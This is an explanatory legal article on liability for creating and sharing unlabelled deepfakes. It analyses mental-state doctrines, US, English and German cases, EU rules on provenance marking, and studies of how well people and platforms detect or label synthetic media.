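# Liability for Making and Sharing Unlabeled Synthetic Media: Knowledge, Intent and Safe Harbours

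## The chain from maker to viewer, and the legal terms

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that software, including artificial intelligence (AI), has generated or substantially altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a person, place or event realistically enough that viewers could take it for authentic. The European Union's AI Act applies the term to realistic fakes of objects, places and events as well as people, while Härtlein's article on German criminal law, *Täuschend echt, strafrechtlich relevant?* (2025), limits it to realistic depictions of people made with deep learning.

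When a deepfake harms someone, several parties may have contributed: the maker who generated or altered the content, the sharers who passed it on, and the platform that hosted the copies. Criminal guilt depends on what each person knew or intended, which lawyers call mens rea (Latin for "guilty mind"), so two people who posted the same file can be in different legal positions. Platforms can often rely on a safe harbour, a rule that shields an intermediary from liability for other people's content, usually on conditions.

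### From the tool to the viewer

The maker of a synthetic video types a prompt or uploads photographs to a generating tool, which returns a file. That file can carry a label, meaning a notice that viewers can see, such as a mark in the corner of the frame. It can also carry a provenance signal, which is machine-readable information about its origin. One kind is metadata, stored in the file alongside the picture. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes how the C2PA standard, developed by an industry coalition, adds a digital signature to the metadata, so that any tampering breaks the signature. Another kind of provenance signal is an invisible watermark, a pattern of slight changes to the image or sound that a decoder can read.

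Any of these may be missing from the start. C2PA (2025) describes its standard as opt-in. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, examined the output of ten popular tools in September 2026 and found wide differences in how it was marked. Google's Gemini embedded metadata, C2PA credentials and an invisible watermark, and added a visible mark. Files from Luma, a video and image generator, had a visible mark but nothing machine-readable. Young and colleagues expect more and more content to come from software running offline on people's own devices, where provenance methods are hard to secure.

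Someone further along the chain can lose or remove whatever the tool attaches. Novices can remove a visible label with widely available software, and a screenshot produces a new file without the old metadata. A watermark is sturdier because, as *SynthID-Image* (2025) explains, it is within the content, but Young and colleagues cite methods that remove even strong watermarks with little damage to the picture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still treats both watermarks and metadata as useful.

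Files also lose signals on platforms. When Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded files to four platforms and downloaded what they could, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools read. Platforms can also miss signals that survive. IPTC, a standards body for news media, describes a March 2026 test in which Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI tool as AI-generated, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not because they weren't checking the metadata field that Meta uses. Platforms also add their own on-screen labels, but of the four audited, only TikTok consistently wrote its label into the downloaded copy. Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in the post's description, a click or two away from the video.

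A viewer can therefore conclude little from a missing label. Looking for labels also carries a risk, because the absence of C2PA metadata can count against even genuine content, as the World Privacy Forum observes. A valid signal does not settle whether a video is truthful either. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) explains that a credential or watermark is evidence of how a file was made, while the event and the caption still need independent corroboration. For example, the same synthetic street scene is harmless as an illustration but dangerous when someone presents it as a real crisis.

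### One video, four people and a platform

Ana uses an AI tool to make a realistic video of a real person without their consent. The tool stamps a visible label on the video. Ana sends it to Ben, who crops the label out and posts the video on a platform. Chloe reads comments under Ben's post that call it fake, thinks they may well be right, and reposts it without checking. Dev sees Chloe's repost, where the comments do not appear. He believes the video is real and reposts it too. The platform hosts every copy.

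The video comes in three variants, each with real precedents.

- **The sexual video** shows a private individual naked or having sex. The Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum strafrechtlichen Schutz von Persönlichkeitsrechten vor Deepfakes* (2025), a bill from the chamber that represents Germany's states, recounts a case in Spain in which someone took photographs of more than 20 girls from their Instagram accounts, used AI to make the girls appear naked, and shared the results in WhatsApp groups.
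- **The election video** shows a candidate admitting to fraud shortly before a vote. Härtlein describes the Slovak precedent of 2023, an audio clip released two days before polling in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the election with a journalist. The conversation never took place.
- **The false emergency** shows a mayor ordering residents to flee a chemical leak that has not happened. A fake picture of an attack on the Pentagon, which Härtlein also mentions, had an immediate effect on the stock market.

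### The ladder of mental states

Much of the vocabulary for mens rea comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that American legal scholars produced in 1962 and many US states have drawn on. According to *Mens Rea* (Foster, 2021), a report for the US Congress, the Code reduced nearly eighty terms to five levels and defined them separately for a person's conduct, the circumstances and the results. The fact that a video is synthetic is a circumstance, and harm to somebody is a result. The table sets out the levels for circumstances and results, and adds wilful blindness, which many courts treat as equivalent to knowledge.

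| Mental state | Circumstance: the video is synthetic | Result: someone suffers harm |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The sharer is aware of it, or believes or hopes that it is so | The sharer wants the harm |
| Knowledge | The sharer is aware of it | The sharer is aware that harm is practically certain |
| Wilful blindness | The sharer thinks it highly probable and avoids finding out | Does not apply: the doctrine concerns existing facts |
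| Recklessness | The sharer consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it is so | The sharer consciously disregards such a risk of harm |
| Negligence | The sharer should be aware of such a risk | The sharer should be aware of such a risk |
| Strict liability | The sharer's state of mind is irrelevant | The sharer's state of mind is irrelevant |

In *Borden v. United States* (2021), a plurality of the US Supreme Court ranked purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence in descending order of culpability. Under the Model Penal Code, proof of a more culpable mental state satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one. Recklessness and negligence both require a "gross deviation" from acceptable conduct, so an ordinary lapse of attention is not criminal negligence.

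Ben knows that the video is synthetic because he saw the label and cropped it out. The cropping is also strong evidence that he wanted viewers to be deceived. Ana knows that the video is synthetic too, but whether she is at fault for the deception is less clear, because the copy she gave Ben was labelled. If she realised that he would probably remove the label and sent the video anyway, she was reckless about viewers being misled. If they had planned it together, her purpose was to deceive.

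Which term applies to Chloe depends on her state of mind. On the facts above, she is reckless if a court finds that the risk was substantial and that her disregard of it was a gross deviation. If she had never opened the comments, she would be negligent at most. If she had been fairly sure that the video was fake and had refused to open a linked fact-check for fear of what it would show, she would be wilfully blind. For wilful blindness, US federal courts require both a belief that the fact is highly probable and deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Under the Code's looser rule, awareness of a high probability is enough for knowledge unless the person actually believes the contrary. Foster reports the criticism that, for circumstances, the line between knowledge and recklessness depends on the difference between a high probability and a substantial risk, and that nobody has said quite where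 that line falls.

The exception for actual belief protects Dev because he believes the video is real. However foolish that belief is, he does not know that the video is synthetic. He might be negligent if the video had glaring flaws or came from a source notorious for hoaxes. Otherwise, he would be liable only under a strict liability rule.

Civil-law countries such as Germany classify mental states differently, as does South Africa, whose law has mixed roots. They recognise a form of intention called dolus eventualis, in which a person foresees that a result may follow, accepts that possibility and goes ahead. The result need not be likely, but the person must actually have foreseen that it might happen. What a sensible person would have foreseen is relevant only to negligence. If Chloe thinks "it may be fake, and if so, too bad", she has dolus eventualis. If she sees the same risk but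 sincerely trusts that the video will turn out to be real, German lawyers would call her consciously negligent. Dolus eventualis ordinarily counts as intention, so a German offence that requires intention can apply to Chloe in the first case, whereas an American offence that requires knowledge may not.

### Four facts a sharer may or may not know

A statute that punishes "knowingly" sharing a deepfake leaves open what the sharer has to know. It could be that the content is synthetic, that the person shown did not consent, that the content misleads, or that it will cause harm. People often know one of these things without knowing another.

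A person can be right about whether a video is synthetic but wrong about consent, or the reverse. Someone who sees an AI label on a video of an actor may wrongly assume that the actor licensed the likeness. If Dev takes the sexual video for a leaked private recording, he is wrong about its origin but right that the person shown never agreed to its circulation. His mistake may not help him. The *Model Penal Code* denies the defence of mistake to a person who would have been guilty of another offence had the facts been as he supposed, although it reduces the grade of the conviction to that of the other offence. Where sharing a real intimate recording without consent is a crime, Dev would have been guilty of it had the video been real.

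Knowing that a video is synthetic also differs from knowing that it misleads. Chloe could repost the election video with the words "look at this ridiculous fake". She would know that it was synthetic and have good reason to think her followers would not be fooled, at least until one of them copied the video without her comment. An aide who spent the evening with the candidate, by contrast, would know that the confession never happened but might think an impressionist had recorded it.

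Harm is even further removed. In the emergency variant, Dev passes on the warning to save lives. Ben may know that the video is synthetic and that people will believe it, yet expect nothing worse than embarrassment for the town hall. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that he was practically certain of a crash on the evacuation route, though recklessness about one would be much easier to prove. In the election variant, Dev may be eager to damage the candidate. He would then have the harmful purpose without the knowledge, because he thinks the damage is deserved.

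Legislatures differ on which facts the accused's mental state must concern. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares offences concerning sexual deepfakes. In England and Wales, the offence of creating an intimate image depends on consent, or a reasonable belief in it. The Irish offence of sharing one without consent requires intent to cause harm or recklessness about causing it. One branch of the Dutch offence requires that the person knew, or reasonably should have known, that the image was made deliberately and without consent. A statute can attach different mental states to different facts. If it names only one mental state, the *Model Penal Code* applies it to every material element unless a contrary purpose plainly appears.

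The choice of fact also determines which wrongs the law covers. The Bundesrat bill would punish making a fake available to a third person if it gives the appearance of a true recording and violates the rights of the person shown. Härtlein (2026) objects that an offence limited to deception misses central forms of abuse. Nobody who sees a celebrity's face in a clip on a deepfake pornography site thinks the events are real, especially if the clip is labelled, but the intrusion remains. The objection is persuasive for sexual deepfakes but much less so for false emergencies, where a label that everyone sees and understands removes most of the danger. The bill may not settle the matter, because the German justice ministry has since published its own draft law on digital violence, which Härtlein also discusses.

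### Criminal, civil and regulatory liability

The state normally brings a criminal case to punish an offender, and in common-law countries the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The court can impose a fine or prison. Under the Bundesrat bill, the maximum prison sentence would be two years, or five if the offender makes the fake public or if it shows something from the most private sphere of life. The bill would also let victims in Germany prosecute the new offence privately. The prosecution must also connect the file to a person, which forensic analysis of the content may not be able to do. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) points out that establishing that an image is AI-generated does not reveal who made it, when, with which tool or why.

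In a civil case, the injured person sues to have the harm repaired or stopped. Bailie lists compensation and orders to remove material from platforms among the remedies that countries have introduced. In common-law courts, the claim need only be more likely true than not. A court could therefore acquit Chloe of a crime and still order her to pay on the same evidence, if she had the mental state that the civil wrong requires. The civil and criminal standards of proof are closer in Germany, where a civil judge must also be fully convinced of disputed facts.

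Regulatory liability arises when a public authority enforces duties laid on a business or profession. The authority, which usually pursues companies, commonly investigates and imposes the penalty itself, subject to appeal. The standard of proof varies with the country and the sanction. In the European Union, as Rijsbosch and colleagues explain, the AI Act governs the generation of synthetic media and the Digital Services Act governs its dissemination on platforms. The AI Act requires the company behind Ana's tool to build in machine-readable marking. If the company fails to do so, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher, according to Young and colleagues. Ana may have no duties under that Act, which exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity.

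These routes can be used together. Over the sexual video, a prosecutor could charge Ben, while the person shown could sue him and Ana for damages and ask a court to order the platform to delete every copy, including Dev's. Strict liability also exists in criminal law. Foster describes a class of "public welfare" crimes for which American courts do not require the defendant to have known the facts that made the conduct illegal. When deciding whether a crime belongs to this class, courts consider, among other factors, how well placed the defendant was to discover those facts.

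## What the law requires a sharer to know, and how it is proved

### Reading an offence element by element

A prosecutor must prove every element of an offence, meaning each fact that the statute makes part of the crime. Suppose a statute punishes anyone who "knowingly shares a synthetic video of a real person without that person's consent". The court must decide which parts of that phrase "knowingly" applies to. If it applies only to the sharing, Dev is guilty, because he pressed the repost button deliberately. If it also applies to "synthetic", he is not guilty, because he believes the video is real. If it applies to the lack of consent as well, a person who knew the video was synthetic but thought the actor in it had consented is also not guilty.

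The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994). Rubin Gottesman, who ran a video company, had sold an undercover police officer tapes that the performer Traci Lords made before she turned 18. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly" distributed a visual depiction, if it involved a minor in sexually explicit conduct. On the most natural grammatical reading, a distributor needed to know only that he was distributing something. The majority rejected that reading because it would cover a druggist who returns a customer's developed film without looking at it, or a courier delivering a box marked "film". It held that the distributor must know both that the material is sexually explicit and that a performer is a minor. Gottesman still lost, because the ruling saved the statute from a constitutional challenge and the trial judge had found that he knew Lords's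 age.

The majority relied on a presumption that a mental state requirement applies to each element that criminalises "otherwise innocent conduct". Justice Scalia, dissenting, accepted the presumption for silent or ambiguous statutes but not as a reason to override plain text. He also thought it fair to make people who trade in pornography check what they are selling.

What makes sharing synthetic media wrongful depends on the video. For the sexual video, it is the missing consent, since consenting adults may lawfully publish intimate videos. Whether the video is synthetic matters less, because sharing a real recording without consent is wrong too. For the election video, it is the fakery, since a genuine recording of a candidate admitting to fraud would be news that people had every right to share. A court that followed *X-Citement Video* would therefore have good reason to require that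 the sharer was aware of the missing consent for the sexual video, and of the fakery for the election video and the false emergency.

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a US federal statute on intimate images, makes it a crime to "knowingly publish a digital forgery" of an adult if, among other conditions, the person shown did not consent, but it attaches no mental state to that condition. The Congressional Research Service (2025), in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, noted that Congress did not define "knowingly". The Act's parallel offence for authentic images covers a publisher who "knew or reasonably should have known" that the person expected privacy. A prosecutor might argue that Congress, having included that standard in the offence for authentic images, meant to leave it out of the offence for forgeries.

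The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Elonis v. United States* (2015). Anthony Elonis had posted violent rap-style lyrics on Facebook about his estranged wife, his co-workers and a kindergarten class, often with disclaimers that the lyrics were fictitious. The federal threats statute did not mention any mental state. Prosecutors argued that because neighbouring provisions expressly required an intent to extort, Congress must have wanted no intent requirement here. The Court replied that the contrast showed only that Congress had not confined this offence to extortion. It reversed the conviction because the trial judge had told jurors to ask how a reasonable person would expect others to take the posts, which is a test of negligence. The Court said the mental state requirement is met if the defendant means to threaten or knows that readers will see a threat, but it did not decide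 whether recklessness is enough.

If a federal statute on synthetic media does not specify a mental state, *Elonis* makes it hard to convict someone for sharing a fake merely because a reasonable person would have spotted it. The decision does not stop Congress from explicitly adopting a negligence standard, because *Elonis*, like *X-Citement Video*, interprets a statute. Neither ruling binds a state court interpreting its own state's criminal code.

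### Constitutional limits on punishing speech without fault

The US First Amendment's protection of free speech binds both federal and state legislatures. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court used it to strike down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers criminally liable for having an obscene book in the shop, whether or not they knew what was in it. The bookseller, Eleazer Smith, had been sentenced to 30 days in jail over a pulp novel he had never read, according to Middle Tennessee State University's entry on the case.

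Obscenity has no constitutional protection, so the Court was concerned about the ordinance's effect on lawful books. A seller who faces jail for any obscene page will stock only books he has inspected, and customers lose access to lawful ones he had no time to read. California compared the ordinance to food safety laws, which can hold a distributor liable however careful he was. The Court answered that a state may impose such strict liability on food sellers but not on booksellers, because the Constitution protects the circulation of books.

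The same reasoning threatens any US law that would jail people for sharing a deepfake regardless of what they knew, because users who could not be sure that a video was genuine would hesitate to share real footage of a riot or a police shooting. Dev's position differs from Smith's, however, because Smith had not opened the book, while Dev has watched the video and is ignorant only of its origin. The Court has not decided whether its rule about knowledge of contents extends to knowledge of origin. In *Smith* it expressly declined to say which mental state the Constitution requires, whether an honest mistake about obscenity would be an excuse, or whether a state could sometimes require a bookseller to investigate. A duty to investigate would matter to Chloe, who had a warning and did not check.

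In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court specified the mental state that prosecutors must prove, but only for threats. Over two years, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a musician who never replied and was so frightened that she cancelled performances. Colorado convicted him of stalking under a reasonable-person test. The Court set the judgment aside and held that the state must prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would regard his words as threatening violence. According to *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, from the University of North Carolina's School of Government, this standard makes some punishable speech harder to prosecute in return for giving people less reason to censor their own lawful speech.

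In *Counterman*, Justice Barrett would have kept the objective test, while Justice Sotomayor considered recklessness too low a standard for threats in general. *The Mens Rea of True Threats* (2025), a Georgetown law review note, also argues that the recklessness standard covers too much speech. For someone who shares a deepfake, the case is only an analogy. It suggests that in the United States a criminal offence based on negligence would be vulnerable to constitutional challenge and that one based on recklessness could survive. But the Court chose recklessness by weighing the harm of threats against the value of the speech that a lower standard would deter. That balance may differ between sexual deepfakes, which contribute little to debate, and political ones.

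A Texas case comes closer to the sharer's position. Texas charged Jordan Jones with disclosing an intimate photograph under a statute that did not say what he had to know about consent. An intermediate court struck the statute down, partly because it could apply to someone who knew nothing about how the picture came about. In *Ex parte Jones* (2021), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, upheld the statute by reading it narrowly. Under that reading, a third party like Jones must have known that he lacked effective consent, or consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk that he lacked it. He must also have obtained the picture in circumstances where the person shown could reasonably expect it to remain private, and have knowingly or recklessly identified her, causing her harm. The opinion carries less weight because the court did not publish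 it, though Judge Yeary wrote in a concurrence that he would have. A later Texas appeal, *Ex parte Fairchild-Porche*, still applied the same reading. The privacy condition fits synthetic media poorly, because a fabricated picture does not record a private moment and Dev found his copy on a public feed.

### Wilful blindness, reasonable belief and dolus eventualis

A knowledge requirement would be easy to evade if people could avoid liability by choosing not to find out. The leading US authority on this is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then asked a lawyer whether its own fryer infringed any US patents, without telling him that it was a copy. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha went ahead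 with its sales.

Liability depended on whether Pentalpha knew that it was encouraging infringement. The appeals court had required only that the company deliberately disregarded a known risk. The Supreme Court held that this confused recklessness with knowledge, and it applied the two-part test for wilful blindness. Under that test, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha's silence towards its lawyer and its decision to copy a fryer sold abroad, which it knew would carry no US patent markings, were strong evidence of both. A sharer who sees copies of a video with and without an AI label, and picks the unlabelled one to avoid raising questions, is behaving in much the same way.

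Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that courts should not extend a statute by analogy. *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, a Congressional Research Service report, points out that the ruling potentially sets the standard for every federal crime that requires knowledge. Failing to check is not enough to meet the ruling's test for wilful blindness. If Chloe merely scrolls past a link to a fact-check, she has taken no action to stay ignorant. She does take such action if she is fairly sure the video is fake and blocks the friend who keeps sending her the link.

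English law handles consent in sexual offences differently. In *DPP v Morgan* (1975), the House of Lords held that a man who honestly believed a woman consented was not guilty of rape, however unreasonable his belief. Parliament replaced that rule in the Sexual Offences Act 2003 and later applied the new test to the sharing of intimate images. Jurors now ask whether the accused actually believed that the person consented and, if so, whether the belief was reasonable in all the circumstances, including any steps he took to find out. A careless sharer can therefore be guilty without suspecting that the person did not consent. Dev mistakenly thinks the sexual video is a leaked recording, but this does not help him. He has no belief in consent to rely on, and the English offence covers images that only appear to show the person.

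Dolus eventualis, the civil-law form of intention, lies between wilful blindness and the English test. Unlike wilful blindness, it does not require a sharer to think the media is very probably fake or to do anything to stay ignorant. The sharer must, however, have accepted the risk that it was fake. Carelessness alone does not meet this standard, though it can meet the English one. German courts decide whether someone accepted a risk by looking at all the circumstances together, including how obvious the risk was.

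A legislature can also depart from the usual form of intention. Section 187 of the German Criminal Code punishes a person who spreads a false and damaging factual claim about someone "against better knowledge", a standard that dolus eventualis does not meet. Section 186 covers damaging claims that nobody can prove true. Sincerely believing the claim is generally no defence there, though protecting a legitimate interest can be. If a court treated the election video as such a claim, Dev would not be liable under section 187 but might be under section 186.

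### Mistakes about facts and mistakes about law

A mistake of fact helps the accused if it shows that he lacked the required mental state. The classic American example is *Morissette v. United States* (1952), which the Supreme Court discussed in *Elonis*. Joseph Morissette took spent shell casings from a government bombing range, believing the government had abandoned them. The Court reversed his conviction because the offence required him to know that somebody still had rights in them.

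If the offence requires knowledge, an honest mistake is enough to avoid liability. Under a negligence standard or the English test for consent, the mistake must also be reasonable.

Someone who knows all the relevant facts but does not know that they amount to a crime usually has no defence. In *Hamling v. United States* (1974), also discussed in *Elonis*, the Court held that a person who mails obscene material must know its character and nature, but need not know that the law classes it as obscene. Otherwise he could avoid liability "by simply claiming that he had not brushed up on the law". By the same logic, a user who knows that a sexual image is AI-generated cannot rely on his opinion that it falls outside the statutory definition.

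A mistake of fact can look like a mistake of law. Suppose a woman let her boyfriend make a synthetic nude of her, and he posted it. He made a mistake of fact if he misread a message and thought she had agreed to the posting, but a mistake of law if he knew she had agreed only to the making and assumed that was legally enough. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* states that consent to creation does not establish consent to publication.

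Some countries more readily excuse ignorance of the law. In Germany, a person who did not realise he was doing wrong is not guilty if the mistake was unavoidable, and a court may reduce his sentence if it was avoidable. South African courts have gone further since *S v De Blom* (1977), in which the Appellate Division held that genuine ignorance of the law can rule out intention.

### Inferring knowledge from circumstances

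Few sharers admit that they knew. In *Smith*, the Los Angeles authorities argued that booksellers would lie about not having read their stock. The Court answered that no witness needs to have seen the bookseller reading the book, because the circumstances may justify the inference that he knew its contents despite his denial. Justice Black, who agreed with the result but wanted much broader protection, complained that the knowledge requirement would be so easy to meet that it would protect booksellers little. Justice Scalia took the opposite view in *X-Citement Video*, calling a dealer's knowledge of a performer's age "obviously hard to prove". Both can be right, because a shop owner handles his stock every day but cannot learn a performer's birth date from a tape.

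In the United States, a judge may tell jurors that they may infer knowledge from the evidence, but not that they must presume it. The inference must also be that the sharer knew the fact the law requires when he shared the media. A caption may show that he knew a video was synthetic without showing what he knew about consent. If he learned a required fact only the day after reposting the video, he did not repost it knowingly.

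| Evidence | What it can show | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | "Look what AI can do" shows awareness that the video is synthetic. "Real footage!" fits both sincere belief and deceit | The sharer copied the caption or was being sarcastic |
| Forum section | A section for deepfakes suggests awareness of the fakery. A section for leaks suggests awareness that consent is missing, but also a belief that the video is real | The section has a vague name, or the site chose it |
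| Warnings in comments | Awareness of a risk, if the sharer read them | Nothing shows that he did. People also call genuine videos fake |
| Removal of a label | The sharer saw the label and did not want others to see it | Software or an earlier sharer cropped the picture |
| Contact with the maker | A request, a payment or receipt of the labelled original can show knowledge of how the video came about | The maker lied, or they discussed something else |
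| Reposting after notice | Awareness of whatever the notice stated | The notice was vague, or he never opened it |

Missing metadata is much weaker evidence that the sharer knew than a cropped label is, because platforms often strip metadata without the user's involvement. Visible flaws should also be weighed carefully, because they will seem obvious to a juror who has spent a week hearing that the video is fake, while the sharer may have watched it once on a phone.

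Investigators usually need several pieces of evidence that support the same conclusion. In *Global-Tech*, the Court considered Pentalpha's market research, its copying, its choice of an overseas model and its failure to tell its lawyer about the copying together. Similar evidence against a sharer might include a cropped label, a private message joking about the fake and a public caption insisting that it is real. The private message would be especially damaging because people have less reason to pretend to a friend than to followers.

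### Moving Chloe and Dev up the ladder

Chloe thought that the comments calling the video fake might well be right. That thought counts against her legally, but the prosecutor has to prove she had it. If the platform's records show only that the comments existed, the case for anything above negligence is weak. A like or a reply under one of them would show that she read it. A message to a friend such as "probably AI, posting it anyway" would show that she was aware of the risk and indifferent to it, which could be enough for recklessness or, in Germany, dolus eventualis.

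If the sharer was already fairly sure that the video was fake, telling Ben not to send her the original would be evidence of wilful blindness. If Ben sent it, with the label still in the corner, before she posted the cropped version, she knew the video was fake. If she also deleted every warning under her post, jurors could infer that she wanted to deceive her followers.

Dev starts lower on the scale of fault because he believed the video. A history of reposting from the same hoax account might make him negligent. Evidence that he had doubts would support a finding of recklessness. Suppose he texted his sister "is this real?" and reposted the election video before she answered. He was aware that it might be fake, so a court would then ask how large the risk was and whether anything justified taking it. Recklessness covers only unjustifiable risks, and in the false emergency the risk might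 be justified. If Dev believed that chlorine might be drifting towards his neighbours, he had a reason to warn them before he was sure.

Notice can give Dev knowledge he lacked when he first shared a video, though its effect depends on who sends it and what it concerns. If the woman in the sexual video writes to him that she never agreed to its circulation, he can hardly claim afterwards that he still believes she consented, whether or not he accepts that the video is synthetic. A candidate's denial proves less, because a candidate who really had confessed to fraud would probably deny it too. A detailed fact-check that identifies the original footage is better evidence, provided the prosecutor can show that Dev opened it. Under a knowledge standard, his first repost would still be innocent, but what he has since learned would count if he posted the video again. If he only leaves the old post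 up, a court would have to decide whether the offence covers a failure to delete.

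## Whether people who share can tell that content is synthetic

Dev says he believed the video was real. How plausible that is, and how much the law could fairly expect of him, depends on whether people can recognise synthetic media. In recent experiments, untrained participants scored from about 50%, the same as guessing, to about 90%, and their scores depended heavily on which generator had made the pictures.

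### People who are looking for fakes

Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, describes a web experiment in which 165 users completed 233 sessions. In each session, the user judged whether each of 20 pictures of people was real or AI-generated. Users were right 54% of the time (52% on the synthetic pictures and 56% on the real ones). Pavão made the test hard on purpose by running each prompt several times in the image generator Midjourney and keeping the most realistic results, reasoning that people who post such pictures also choose their best ones.

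*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested 136 people without forensic training on the kinds of photographs that turn up in consumer and insurance disputes, such as receipts, dented cars and spoiled food. Each person saw 20 pictures, half of them genuine, and the researchers did not select the best fakes for the other half. Participants got 64.8% of their definite judgements right, but they caught 93% of the pictures from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus and only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They also rejected 35.8% of the genuine photographs, including about half of the genuine receipts.

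Newer generators do not always make more convincing fakes. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed 524 people real faces mixed with faces from one of five generators. When judging one face at a time, untrained participants were correct about 57% of the time when the fakes came from StyleGAN2 (2020), about 89% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024), and between 75% and 82% with OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025). This is probably because the newer pictures look over-polished, which is easier to notice than small flaws in skin or hair. A maker who discards the glossy results, as Pavão did, would probably fool more people.

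Training helped mainly when it focused on the generator that made the face. A short training video and five practice questions about the typical flaws of GPT-5 faces raised accuracy on those faces from 82% to 94%. General training on all five generators did not significantly improve accuracy on GPT-5 faces, and for single Stable Diffusion 3.5 faces it lowered accuracy from 88% to 81%. People who come across a video online rarely know which tool made it, so they would not know which flaws to look for.

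It is also unclear whether looking longer helps. In Pavão's test, quick answers were close to random and accuracy rose with viewing time. Tan and colleagues found the reverse, with accuracy falling from 72% in the fastest fifth of answers to 61% in the slowest fifth, which typically took two minutes. People spend longer on pictures they are unsure about, so neither result shows how taking more care over the same picture would affect the same person's accuracy.

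### People who are only scrolling

Everyone in these experiments knew that some of the pictures were fake. People who share pictures usually get no such warning and look more briefly. Pavão's users took an average of 7.3 seconds per picture, and Pavão expects accuracy to be lower at scrolling speed.

In an older experiment that comes closer to ordinary viewing, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed UK adults five videos of the actor Tom Cruise and asked whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. Of the people whose videos included a deepfake, 32.9% said yes, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only genuine videos. The researchers told a third group in advance that at least one video was fake, and only 21.6% of that group picked out the deepfake and no other video. The experiment used a single high-quality deepfake with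 neutral content, so the result may not hold for clumsy fakes or for shocking ones that invite scrutiny.

Synthetic voices may be even harder to detect, which matters for fakes like the Slovak election clip. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 listeners to mark every stretch of a recording that sounded artificial. In fully synthetic clips, listeners marked only 8.3% of the speech. Their combined marks showed that they noticed something wrong in these clips but took them for genuine recordings with fake passages spliced in. The study used only five fully synthetic clips.

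Groups that discuss a picture can do better than most individuals. On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, members post media and debate whether it is real. Some posters already know the answer, which a bot reveals after 12 hours. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, compared the forum's prevailing view with the answer for 285 such posts and found that it was right on 72.3%. The forum missed 24 of 119 synthetic posts and called 55 of 166 real ones fake, and over the year it became more likely to call real posts fake. Because the members are enthusiasts who were looking for fakes and had half a day to find them, their accuracy is a better guide to what Chloe could learn from a good comment thread than to what she could see for herself.

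### How often platforms supply a label

People who can't tell by looking whether content is synthetic might look for a label. Rijsbosch and colleagues measured how often Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube provide one. At the end of August 2026, they searched each platform for 20 keywords from new accounts. Fifteen of the keywords, such as "flood" and "war", concerned subjects where the EU's Digital Services Act expects large platforms to limit "systemic risks" to elections, public security and fundamental rights. The other five concerned AI itself. The searches produced 10,722 usable posts, and three of the researchers annotated a random 500 to identify those that met the EU's definition of a deepfake.

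They found 75 deepfakes, 43 of them among the 400 posts found through the risk keywords. Only 14 of those 43 (33%) had a platform label, whether the platform or the uploader had added it. Posts found through the AI keywords had labels more often, perhaps because people who write "madewithai" under a video are less likely to want to hide that it is synthetic. The deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

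The researchers also checked whether the platforms labelled their test uploads, which they made from 17 pictures and videos. A day later, 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%, carried a label:

| Platform | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |

Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable signals that free tools could detect, so missing signals cannot explain most of the misses. The files came straight from the generator, whereas a deepfake in circulation may already have passed through a platform that stripped its signals. This could help to explain why the rate for real posts was lower.

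The audit has limits. If its 43 deepfakes are treated as a random sample, the true labelling rate for such posts could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. But the keyword searches do not represent everything on a platform, and the audit did not examine how many deepfakes the platforms had removed. The annotators counted a post as synthetic only when they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. They also often disagreed at first about what met the legal definition. The upload test used one account on a single day, with one prompt for a person walking down a street.

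### What a missing label tells a sharer

Suppose that 10% of posts are synthetic, that 33% of those carry a label, and that no real post does. The 10% is an assumption, although the audit found a similar share of deepfakes (11%) among the posts from risk keywords. Out of 1,000 posts:

1. 100 are synthetic and 900 are real.
2. 33 of the synthetic posts carry a label, which leaves 67 without one.
3. Together with the 900 real posts, that makes 967 unlabelled posts.
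4. The chance that an unlabelled post is synthetic is therefore 67 ÷ 967, or about 6.9%.

The missing label lowers the chance that the content is synthetic only slightly, from 10% to 6.9%. If the labelling rate were 20% instead, the chance would be 8.2%, and if it were 47%, the chance would be 5.6%.

Suppose the sharer studies the unlabelled post and decides that it looks fake. If he is right 54% of the time on real and synthetic posts alike, he will correctly suspect about 36 of the 67 synthetic posts and wrongly suspect 414 of the 900 real ones. About 8% of the 450 posts he suspects are therefore fake, which is about one percentage point higher than the share among all 967 posts.

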